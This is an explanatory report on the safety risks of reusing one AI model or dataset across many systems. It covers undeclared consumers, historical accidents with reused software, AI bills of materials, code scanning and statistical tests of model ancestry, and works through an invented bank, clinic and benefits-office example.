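# Reusing one AI model or dataset in many systems: the safety problems and how to manage them

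## What a shared AI component is and why reusing it is a safety problem

An AI component is a model, dataset or AI service built into a larger system. Examples include the language model behind a shop's help chat and the labelled X-rays a company uses to train diagnostic software. Most organisations use some components that others made, often for another purpose. A component is shared when it is part of several systems. A fault, change or ban that arises in one system can then affect the others, even if the organisations that run them have never heard of each other.

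"System" here covers more than software. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines a socio-technical system as a combination of humans and technology with a particular structure, which produces specific results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common accuracy score) uses a broader definition of an AI system that includes procurement, approval procedures and staff incentives, along with the model and its data. The broader definition suits the question of reuse because the people and procedures around a component change most when it moves. A component's setting is the purpose, people, data and procedures that surround its use. For example, two hospitals can use an identical model in different settings if a doctor at one reads every scan whatever the model outputs, while at the other the model decides which scans a doctor reads.

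A supplier makes or publishes a component, and an integrator builds it into a product or service. Economists call them upstream and downstream firms. One company can be both, buying a model from one firm and selling an adapted version to another.

Much reuse today starts from a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and they or others then adapt to many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further for a narrower task, such as reading radiological images. Integrators often do this without having a copy of the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement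 in which the supplier keeps the model's parameters to itself and charges the downstream firm for both fine-tuning and use.

### How one component comes to serve many purposes

The simplest way to share a model is through a service that many products call. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, and the integrators' products send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. For example, a retailer's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's general-purpose system, and the retailer's rivals may use the same system.

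Models also spread when people copy their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the website Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, and drew their family trees. A language model from IBM, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original: five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were quantised, meaning that someone had stored the weights at lower precision so that the model would need less computing power to run. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, so nearly all the later descendants came from two models that IBM may have had nothing to do with. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models at least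 two rounds of adaptation away from an original. The family trees rely on what uploaders chose to declare, and they omit private copies inside companies.

The third route is a dataset that several teams use to train separate models. These models can have entirely different weights and still have the same gaps, because the same examples were missing or wrong for all of them. Such a dataset can also come from another model. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so any errors in those outputs become part of the student's training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the reasoning of its large model R1 to fine-tune several students. Some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

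How a component is shared determines which systems a correction reaches. When a supplier changes a service, the change affects every product that calls it, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one. Downloaded weights keep their faults until whoever holds the copy replaces it. Correcting a dataset does not fix models already trained on it.

### The Google engineers' warning

Machine-learning engineers ran into a version of this problem inside single companies well before general-purpose models became common. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, and much of their vocabulary is still used. Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that moving quickly now creates later. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems accumulate this debt in ways that ordinary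 software does not, and that engineers have trouble seeing it because it lies between the parts of a system rather than in any one piece of code.

Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model makes predictions from n inputs, x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of x₁ changes and the model retrains, the weights it gives the other n − 1 inputs may change too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a learning setting or the choice of training data. An engineer therefore cannot improve one part of the model and count on the rest staying the same.

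A correction cascade arises when a team has a model for problem A and needs one for a slightly different problem, A′. The quick solution is a small second model that corrects the first one's output. Somebody then builds a third model on the second, for A″. Each layer has learned to correct the particular errors of the layer below, so making the bottom model more accurate can make the whole stack worse. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this an improvement deadlock.

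Sculley and colleagues' most important idea for reuse between organisations is the undeclared consumer. A model writes its predictions to a log or a shared file, and another team builds a system that depends on them without telling the model's owner. When the owner changes the model, the change can break a system the owner has never heard of. More generally, undeclared use is any use of a component that its supplier, or the owner of the system it sits in, does not know about. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions and service agreements to prevent it. These work where an owner controls who can read the output, but a supplier who has put a model's weights on a public website for download no longer has that control.

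The paper is an essay based on experience, with no count of how often any of this happens. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 later studies, sorts the debts it identifies into 31 types, and still treats undeclared consumers as a risk to whole systems. This is decent evidence that engineers still recognise the problem, but little evidence of how common it is.

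In the 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean that signals mix inside a learning system, as x₁ to xₙ do. A shared component is entangled in a wider sense, because it is part of several socio-technical systems and problems can pass through it from one to another. Other papers use the word differently. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to what happens when engineers join AI systems together, including the systems of allied countries. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), "socio-technical entanglement" means that technical and social factors jointly determine whether a risk turns into harm, which can be true of a component that nobody shares.

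### Two accidents with reused software

A component that has worked for years and meets its specification can still be unsafe in the next system, as two accidents from before modern AI show.

The first flight of Ariane 5, a new European rocket, lasted about 40 seconds on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to navigation software reused almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The unit that tracks the rocket's movements ran an alignment routine that is useful only before lift-off. On the older rockets, the designers had let the routine run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could restart without a realignment of 45 minutes or more. This had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The board presumed that the team kept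 it because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise.

During those 40 seconds, the routine calculated a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might not fit, but they protected only four of the conversions because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three values small. They therefore assumed that horizontal speed early in the flight would stay low enough for the number to fit, which was true on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flies a different early path with considerably higher horizontal speeds, and about 37 seconds in, the number became too large to fit.

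The unit then followed its specification, which required it to report any software error and shut down its processor. The designers chose this response because they had random hardware faults in mind, and a spare unit is a good remedy for those. But the spare ran the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, broke up and destroyed itself. The board concluded that the supplier was only following the specification it had received. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of that specification. Nobody ran a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 data, which would have exposed the fault.

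The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer treatment made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine's software was developed from the program for an older machine, the Therac-6, and shared routines with another, the Therac-20. Both older machines could work without a computer, which only added convenience, and their hardware had its own interlocks, safety devices that block the beam when the machine is in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, the company relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of the interlocks.

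This time, the failed assumption was that independent hardware would catch software errors. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same programming error implicated in the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Nobody had noticed the error on the Therac-20 because its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries.

The machine's safety record also misled people. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it on treatment machines in the field, had reduced them. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ (one in a hundred billion), and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure. The company's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, so this was a case of undeclared use within a single firm.

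Ariane's navigation unit met its specification, but the specification was wrong for the new rocket, so checking the unit against it would have missed the fault. The Therac software, by contrast, had a bug, which years of good service hid because the old setting made it harmless. Both components had good records, but those records also depended on the systems around them. This is why Leveson and Turner call safety a quality of the system, and why Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, denies that an AI model can be safe in isolation.

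People still treat a component's success in an old system as evidence that it is safe in a new one. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner to regulators by pointing to its success in a military tanker aircraft. There were important differences in the airliner that pilots were not told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Hardware safeguards have also become less independent of software. In *The Therac-25*, which looks back after thirty years, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

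Developers train general-purpose language models on broad data so that they will cope with new settings, whereas the Ariane routine was written for one rocket, so the lessons from rockets and radiation machines may not fully apply. Broad training probably does make an unexpected failure less likely in any given setting, but the integrator still doesn't know which settings are the exceptions. A language model's limits are also harder to check. The limit that destroyed Ariane 5 was a definite number in readable code, and an engineer who had the new flight path could have checked it in an afternoon. A language model's limits aren't written in a line of code. They depend on its training data, which the integrator has often never seen.

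### Why people reuse components anyway

Organizations reuse AI models mostly because building their own would be worse or not feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which no clinic or town council is going to pay. It also cites a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on another's outputs, excluding the cost of the initial training.

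Reuse can also improve quality, because a supplier with thousands of customers hears about faults that a small team would never run into. There is little hard data on this benefit. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* cites a 37% gain in the accuracy of AI-generated content at organisations that use fine-tuned models, but this is a consultancy's figure that the paper reports second-hand, and it deserves little weight. Reuse also saves time. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge both that engineers with a deadline use whatever is most convenient and that there are often sound reasons to take on technical debt. Leveson and Turner think a clean rewrite would be safer in many cases. That may be right for ordinary software, but most integrators don't have that option with a large language model, so they need to know how to reuse one safely.

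### An invented example: the bank, the clinic and the benefits office

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a general-purpose language model for a bank's complaints desk. It trains the model on old complaints that the bank's staff have marked as urgent or not urgent. At the bank, "urgent" means that a customer is losing money right now or that a legal deadline is close. The model flags urgent messages as they arrive, and a person answers those within the hour. Clerks read all the others by the end of the next working day. The firm tests the model on 2,000 complaints that were not in the training data. Of these, 100 are urgent, and the model flags 95 of them. The bank is satisfied with this result and has good reason to be, because the five missed customers wait a day and the bank can refund whatever the delay cost them.

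The firm then offers the model to others as a service and also publishes the weights. A clinic connects its patient inbox to the service. A contractor for a city benefits office downloads the weights, tunes them a little further on a few hundred letters from claimants, and installs the result. The bank doesn't know about either use. The firm knows the clinic is a customer but doesn't know about the benefits office. Both new users have read that the model catches 95 out of 100 urgent messages.

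At the clinic, though, "urgent" means that someone's health is in danger. A patient who writes that her arm has felt odd since breakfast, and apologizes for being a nuisance, does not sound much like a bank customer reporting fraudulent charges on his credit card. Her message may be unlike anything in the model's training data, just as Ariane 5's speed was outside the range the old software could handle. The clinic also leaves unflagged messages until a nurse has time for them, which takes three or four days in a bad week. At the bank, clerks read every message by the next day, so they were a safeguard against the model's mistakes, as the Therac-20's interlocks were against software errors. No one at the clinic knows that the bank's system included this safeguard.

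At the benefits office, by contrast, an urgent letter may not sound urgent. Many claimants write in a second language, some through a relative, and a family facing eviction on Friday may send a polite question about a form. Some of these claimants are also patients at the clinic.

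## Finding out which systems depend on a component

The clinic's staff did not know that a bank was involved, so they did not ask how the bank dealt with unflagged messages. An organisation can check a component's earlier uses only if it knows about them, so the first step is to list the systems that depend on it.

Integrators and suppliers both need such a list. An integrator traces upstream from its product to the models and datasets it depends on, while a supplier traces downstream from its model to the products that use it, so that it can warn people when it finds a fault. The integrator's job is easier because it knows where to start and usually has a contract with a supplier. A supplier that has published weights on a public website has to find users who were never required to identify themselves.

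An integrator should start a table with one row for each job that AI does in its product or office, since one supplier may provide several models and one model may do several jobs. Each row should list the purpose, the supplier, the exact model and version, and each earlier model it was made from, back to one trained from scratch, along with any datasets the integrator can identify for these models. It should also list how the integrator knows each of these things and when it last checked.

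If the integrator doesn't know, "unknown" is an acceptable entry. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) advise security teams to write down and justify their assumptions about any AI component they cannot inspect. Their advice is about attacks, but it is just as useful for ordinary faults. Someone can later check an entry such as "we assume these two products use different models, because both suppliers told us so in March".

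### What suppliers declare

The easiest method is to read what the supplier has published and ask about the rest. A model card is a short document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models and that Microsoft publishes similar "Transparency Notes". These documents have no common structure and are mostly prose, so an integrator has to read each one. A model card also helps only if the product's vendor has disclosed that it uses that model.

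The family trees that Laufer and colleagues built from uploaders' declarations also show that documentation shrinks from one generation of models to the next. Two thirds of the models had a model card, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An integrator who picks a model several steps from the original therefore has to trace more ancestors, usually with less documentation.

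Other details on a model's page can mislead. The declared task differed between parent and child in 23% of pairs, and the licence differed in 15%. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in ways that depart from the parent's terms, so an integrator who reads only the child's licence may violate those terms. Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent have descriptions that are, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent's, so searching for a matching description is a poor way to find where a model came from.

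*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who build software on GitHub with such models.

| Answer | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ancestry beyond the immediate parent | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Call disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
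| Find the information scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Find that the creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Verify the base model from tags and cards on the platform | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Verify it by manual audit or by inspecting the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

So most producers and consumers trace no further back than the parent, and the most common way to check a declaration is to read another declaration. Some of the missing information exists, but not where consumers look for it. Ajibode and colleagues asked producers and consumers where 20 types of information belong, and their answers differed significantly for 16. Producers tend to put training settings in the README file, for example, while consumers look in the configuration files. An integrator should check the README, the configuration files, the linked code and any paper before concluding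 that a supplier has left something out.

Time pressure seems to be a bigger cause of incomplete documentation than secrecy. Nearly two thirds of producers said that time pressure often or always keeps them from documenting a model fully, while about a tenth said the same of base-model details being proprietary. But these producers publish their models openly, and companies selling closed products have more reason to keep details secret. The survey was also small, with responses from about 7% of the 697 producers and 5% of the 1,838 consumers invited. People willing to spend 20 minutes answering questions about documentation probably care about it more than most, so the true rates of tracing may well be lower.

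### AI bills of materials

Manufacturers have long kept a bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. An integrator with bills from all its suppliers could search them for a model's name in seconds.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two main formats for an AI bill of materials: SPDX, an ISO standard developed by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. A CycloneDX bill starts with the format, its version and a serial number. It can then give each component's name, type, version, standard address, supplier and licence. A model-card section has fields for training datasets, settings, limitations and ethical considerations, and another section links to code and papers.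 SPDX 3.0 also has AI bills, which cover a model's provenance, training data and dependencies. The base model and dataset entries matter most for tracing.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials on 12 May 2026. They include model lineage, dataset provenance, licences, dependency relationships and cryptographic hashes, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The elements are voluntary, but some countries' laws already require parts of them. They supplement the minimum elements for all software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners reissued on 29 July 2026 as *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

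A hash is a short code computed from a file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Comparing hashes works well for finding exact copies of a model, but it can't find models derived from it, because fine-tuning or quantising a model changes the file and therefore the hash.

In practice the important fields are often empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator fills in a CycloneDX bill from the model's public page and scores it out of 100 based on which fields it could fill. The average score was 54 and the highest was 69. Every bill had the required fields, but the model-card part was only about 20% complete on average. The bills listed a licence for 73% of models and a training dataset for 39%. Almost all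 had text in the description field, but it was placeholder text in all but 211.

Some of this may be due to the generator. The score for one group of fields was 40% for nearly every model, which looks more like a limit of the tool than a coincidence among thousands of uploaders. Either way, if a model's public page leaves out an ancestor, a bill generated from that page will too, so the integrator can learn nothing about where the model came from even when all the required fields are correct.

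A bill of materials made during training is better evidence than one reconstructed from memory. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that records the datasets, settings and hashes while training runs and then signs the result. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that produces SPDX bills by combining records from a team's training software with text written by a language model. Its developers have not yet tested it in a company. A buyer should ask which entries came from the records and which from the language model.

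### Scanning code for calls that load a model

An organisation that has a product's source code can search the code for the models it loads. Programs usually load a public model with a recognisable command, such as `from_pretrained()`, followed by the model's name. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, collected 355 patterns for such commands from 26 Python libraries and searched for them in public code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. They found 730,891 matching files in 239,586 projects.

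Simple text matching is often wrong. The researchers read 383 of the files and found that 73 (19%) were false alarms. Some matches were in code comments, demonstration files or copies of other people's packages, and some were unrelated commands with the same name. Simple matching also misses models whose names are stored in a variable and passed to the loading command later. The researchers therefore wrote a scanner that follows variables through the code. Compared with an earlier scanner on the same files, it produced 52% fewer false alarms and found 64% more of the files that really load a model.

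This kind of scan will still miss a model that the product calls over the internet with an ordinary web request, or one whose name an administrator types into a settings page after installation. It also identifies only the model that the code loads. If that model is a fine-tuned version of another, the integrator has to use the supplier's declarations to trace the original.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues then studied how these dependencies change. They narrowed their sample to 323 mature, active projects with regular releases, 4,988 releases in total, and compared the models in each release with those in the next. Out of 2,814 transitions between releases, 406 (14%) involved a change of models and 1,073 (38%) a change of software libraries.

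Of the 1,426 individual changes developers made to their use of models, 89% were additions (including loading an existing model in a second place), 8% were removals and 3% were replacements. Lines of development that increased their use of models typically ended with twice as many as they started with. Developers documented only 38% of all changes and 17% of removals.

Part of the gap between models and libraries probably comes from how the researchers counted changes. For libraries, they counted updates to a new version, which made up 39% of all library changes. They had no such category for models, so a project that moved to a newer version of the same model could look unchanged. An integrator can't assume its models are stable just because the names in its code stay the same.

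Teams should scan again at every release and check whether the product still needs each model. When developers gave a reason for a change, it concerned testing about a third of the time, such as adding a small model to check that the software runs. A model like that may never touch a customer's data, but the list should still include it and state its purpose, because people later find other uses for models that are already installed.

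### Testing whether one model descends from another

Declarations and scans both fail when a supplier conceals what it used. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained its own from scratch, perhaps to get around a licence that restricts commercial use. Customers see only the startup's name on the product. Statistical tests can help detect this because a fine-tuned model keeps many of its parent's peculiarities.

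The strongest tests compare weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started training from different random numbers, as separately trained models do. The test generates altered copies of each model that the same training could equally well have produced, then checks whether the two real models resemble each other more than the copies do. The result is a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if the models were independent. On 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. Training two models on the same data doesn't cause a false positive. But the tester needs both models' weights, and a supplier that hides its base model is unlikely to share them.

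A tester who can see only a product's answers can compare them with those of a model it may be built on. Nikolić and colleagues send random prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected child and count how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. They then repeat the comparison with several unrelated "control" models in place of the suspected parent. If the suspected parent matches the child significantly more often than every control does, they conclude that one descends from the other. On more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed.

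*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a method similar to how a teacher catches pupils who copy. Two pupils giving the same correct answer isn't evidence of copying, but if they make the same unusual mistakes, one probably copied from the other. The researchers give the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. They keep a question only if the model gets it wrong, chooses the same wrong option when the options are reordered, and prefers that option by a clear margin. An unrelated model must also rarely make the same choice. The best 40 questions become the source model's fingerprint.

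The tester then puts each of the 40 questions to the suspect product four times, with the four options in a different order each time. The score is the share of the answers that match the source model's wrong choice:

A = (number of matching answers) / (40 × 4)

A product that matches on 136 of the 160 answers scores 0.85. An answer the tester can't read as one of the options counts as a mismatch.

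Zhang and colleagues tried this on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models; 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8% of the related ones. It found 93.5% in a further trial where some models had extra instructions or a document search added, as commercial products do. Making the fingerprint took about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

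These tests work much better under some conditions than others. In the main *Stemma* trial, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. The main reason seems to be that many suspect models received their questions in a chat format while the source model didn't. When every model received plain text, the best rival method found 82%, against 90% for *Stemma*. *Stemma*'s developers ran these comparisons themselves, on models of modest size with up to 14 billion weights, so an integrator should expect somewhat worse results on a commercial product.

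To make a fingerprint, the tester also needs the source model's numerical scores for each option, which anyone can get from downloadable weights but often only the supplier can get from a closed service. The product must answer multiple-choice questions, which a tool that only sorts messages won't do. *Stemma* assumes that the supplier isn't trying to fool the test, but a supplier could train its model to answer these public questions differently. A match also doesn't show whether one model was built from the other or both were built from a third. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a match score as the sole basis for an accusation.

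Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models developed separately might look related because they trained on similar data. Mistaking this for copying would be unjust in a legal dispute, but the error matters less for safety, since it is useful for a clinic to know that two products make the same unusual mistakes, whatever the reason. Shared mistakes are also one of the few signs of a shared dataset that outsiders can detect, because they otherwise learn about datasets almost entirely through declarations.

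### The clinic's list, before and after

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example uses three AI products: the inbox sorter, a program that drafts notes after a visit, and a chatbot that answers patients' questions on its website. It buys them from three companies. Its office manager keeps this list:

| Product | Supplier | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox sorter | The software firm | The firm's own |
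| Note writer | A medical records company | "Proprietary AI" |
| Website chatbot | A marketing agency | "Proprietary AI" |

The clinic's records list three suppliers and three models. The manager starts with the inbox sorter because its supplier has published the weights and a model card. The card lists the parent model, a general-purpose model we will call G, and describes the fine-tuning data as "complaints to a retail bank", which nobody at the clinic knew before.

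The records company sends an AI bill of materials that lists a "language model (hosted)" without naming it. The manager writes back, and the company confirms that its product sends each request to G over the internet, but the company doesn't know which version of G it uses.

The agency won't say what its chatbot uses. The clinic has no access to the chatbot's code, so it can't scan it. G's weights are public, however, and a consultant makes a fingerprint from them. With the agency's permission, the consultant puts the 160 questions to the chatbot, which gives G's characteristic wrong answer 136 times. Two unrelated models do so 38 and 44 times. The new list looks like this:

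| Product | Supplier | What it rests on | How the clinic knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox sorter | The software firm | The firm's model, fine-tuned on a bank's complaints; made from G | Model card; not tested |
| Note writer | The medical records company | G, as an online service; version unknown | Supplier's written answer |
| Website chatbot | The marketing agency | Probably G or a relative; steps in between unknown | Output test, 136 of 160 |

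If the clinic's manager initially thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot was related to G, a positive result raises that probability to about 99%, based on *Stemma*'s published error rates. A negative result would have lowered it to about 11%, so failing to find a relationship is weaker evidence than finding one. Real products are harder to test than the benchmark, so both figures are probably too extreme.

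The clinic now knows that the products under its three contracts most likely share one underlying model. It therefore can't treat the chatbot as a backup for the inbox sorter merely because a different company sells it, although the three products may not fail on the same patients. The manager can also now ask the records company which version of G it uses and who decides when that version changes, and ask the software firm what the bank meant by "urgent".

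### Searching from the supplier's end

A supplier should begin with its own records. If it runs its model as a service, it knows which accounts call the model, and it can ask each customer which products use it and whether anyone else builds on those products. If it has published the model's weights, it can search Hugging Face for models listed as derived from its own, then for models listed as derived from those, and so on. It can also search public code for commands that load any of these models.

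Ancestry tests can extend the search to products whose makers haven't declared their components, but if a supplier tests many products, many of those it flags will be false positives. Suppose G's maker tests 1,000 products, of which 20 descend from G. At *Stemma*'s rates, it would correctly flag about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the flagged products would not descend from G. The clinic's result was more convincing because the clinic had a specific reason to suspect one product.

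Some suppliers make people register before they can download a model. The supplier can then contact those people when it finds a fault, but not anyone who got a copy from them. Registration also drives some people away. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a developer who switched to another model to avoid a licence agreement and a registration requirement.

None of this would let the software firm find the benefits office. The contractor didn't register and published no model or code, and claimants can't ask exam questions of a program that sorts their letters. The firm can only post a warning where it published the weights and hope that the contractor checks.

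### What public repositories leave out

Almost all the evidence on how people reuse models comes from material they chose to publish. A search of GitHub misses a bank's internal code, and the Hugging Face family trees miss private copies. Public counts are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how large private use is compared with public use. Private users may also behave differently from public ones. A company with strict purchasing rules might keep much better records than the average open-source project, while a small office that installed a model informally might keep none.

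Private models also make it harder to trace how public models are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method to infer the order in which a set of models descended from one another. The method assumes that the set contains every model in the lineage tree. If a company fine-tunes a public model, keeps that version private and releases only a later version built from it, the assumption is false and the reconstructed tree can be wrong.

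Reuse can go unrecorded inside a single organisation too. One producer told Ajibode and colleagues that a clear naming system would let them "stop bugging my coworkers to explain where they stored the latest model weights". Nikolić and colleagues suggest ancestry tests for when an audit finds a problem in one model and the organisation has to work out which of its other teams have built on it.

An organisation searching its own systems has access that outside researchers lack. It can scan its private code and hash every large file on its servers to find exact copies. For altered copies, it has the weights of both the original and the copy, so it can use the stronger tests. It can also check its bills from AI services for accounts that nobody registered.

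## Analysing the hazards of one component in each system that uses it

The clinic now knows that its inbox sorter began at a bank, but it still has to work out how the sorter could hurt a patient. It can't learn this from the bank's test results, and could learn it only partly from a better test of the model, because the outcome also depends on nurses, opening hours and what happens to messages that the model doesn't flag. System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how such factors combine to cause harm. Its best-known author is Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents.

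### Why reliable parts don't make a safe system

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work, starting with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, which an engineer can check by testing the part alone. A system is safe if it doesn't cause losses that people find unacceptable, which depends on how its parts, users and surroundings interact.

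Components that each work as intended can still cause failures when combined. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as a car does on a ferry. Although every device worked as intended, the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A similar problem caused a greater loss with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs normally set off the sensors too, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

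Whether the lander's software failed depends on the standard one uses. Like Ariane 5's navigation unit, it met its written requirements but not the needs of the mission, since it treated an unfolding leg as a landing.

Kroll and colleagues discuss an AI model that American health providers used to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. It used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have fixed this.

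Leveson also claims that an unreliable part can belong to a safe system. Dobbe gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong. This is usually acceptable because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Similarly, the bank's sorter misses one urgent complaint in twenty, but clerks find the missed ones by the next working day. If the sorter missed half of the urgent complaints, the clerks would still find them, but the refunds might cost more than the sorter saves.

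Engineers often learn about a whole by studying its parts, and this works well for some properties, such as weight. According to Leveson and Thomas, the method requires that the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole, that there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and that the analyst can examine interactions in pairs and then combine them. An AI component that people work with breaks most of these conditions. For example, a nurse who trusts the sorter may put off reading the unflagged messages, so installing the sorter changes how another part of the system behaves.

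### The curse of flexibility

Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so people keep adding functions to it. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". The limit becomes how much complexity people can understand, and she argues that the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do. When a fault appears, a team under commercial pressure usually adds another layer of software instead of changing the design.

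Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Nobody fully understands how a large model works, and its makers hope that many companies will build products on it. He adds that many serious software problems come from outsourcing, which separates programmers from the people who know the work the software is for. General-purpose models separate them further. The developers of G, the model underlying the clinic's sorter, have probably never thought about a three-day backlog of patients' messages.

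The clinic can't simplify G, but it can restrict what the sorter does. A sorter that can only add flags, not delete messages or send replies, has far fewer ways to cause harm.

### Writing down what the supplier assumed

Carmakers have a procedure for parts that a supplier develops before it knows which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible car and writes down its assumptions about that car, such as how quickly the driver must get a warning or which other device will take over after a failure. It then develops the part to suit them. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the real car. If one is false, someone has to change the part, change the car or show that the difference is harmless.

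AI suppliers could do the same. This would be the software firm's list for its sorter, checked against both customers:

| Assumption | At the bank | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" means losing money or facing a legal deadline | True | False: it means danger to health |
| People state their problem plainly | Mostly true | Often false |
| Someone answers flagged messages within the hour | True | Only when the clinic is open |
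| Someone reads all other messages by the next working day | True | False: three or four days in a bad week |
| The organisation can make good the harm from a missed message | Usually true | Often false |

The firm probably never wrote this list, because most of these things were too ordinary at the bank to notice. Its engineering records may not help much either. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, interviewed people who develop and manage machine-learning models in the financial industry. They found that the usual practices cover data, software and technical performance but leave out most of the setting, including the people affected and the decisions that follow from a prediction. All the organisations in that part of the study used the same outside vendor, so this is evidence about a few firms rather than the industry. Still, an integrator should try to talk to someone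 who worked with the component in its old setting, such as a clerk at the bank, who could have told the clinic about the next-day rule.

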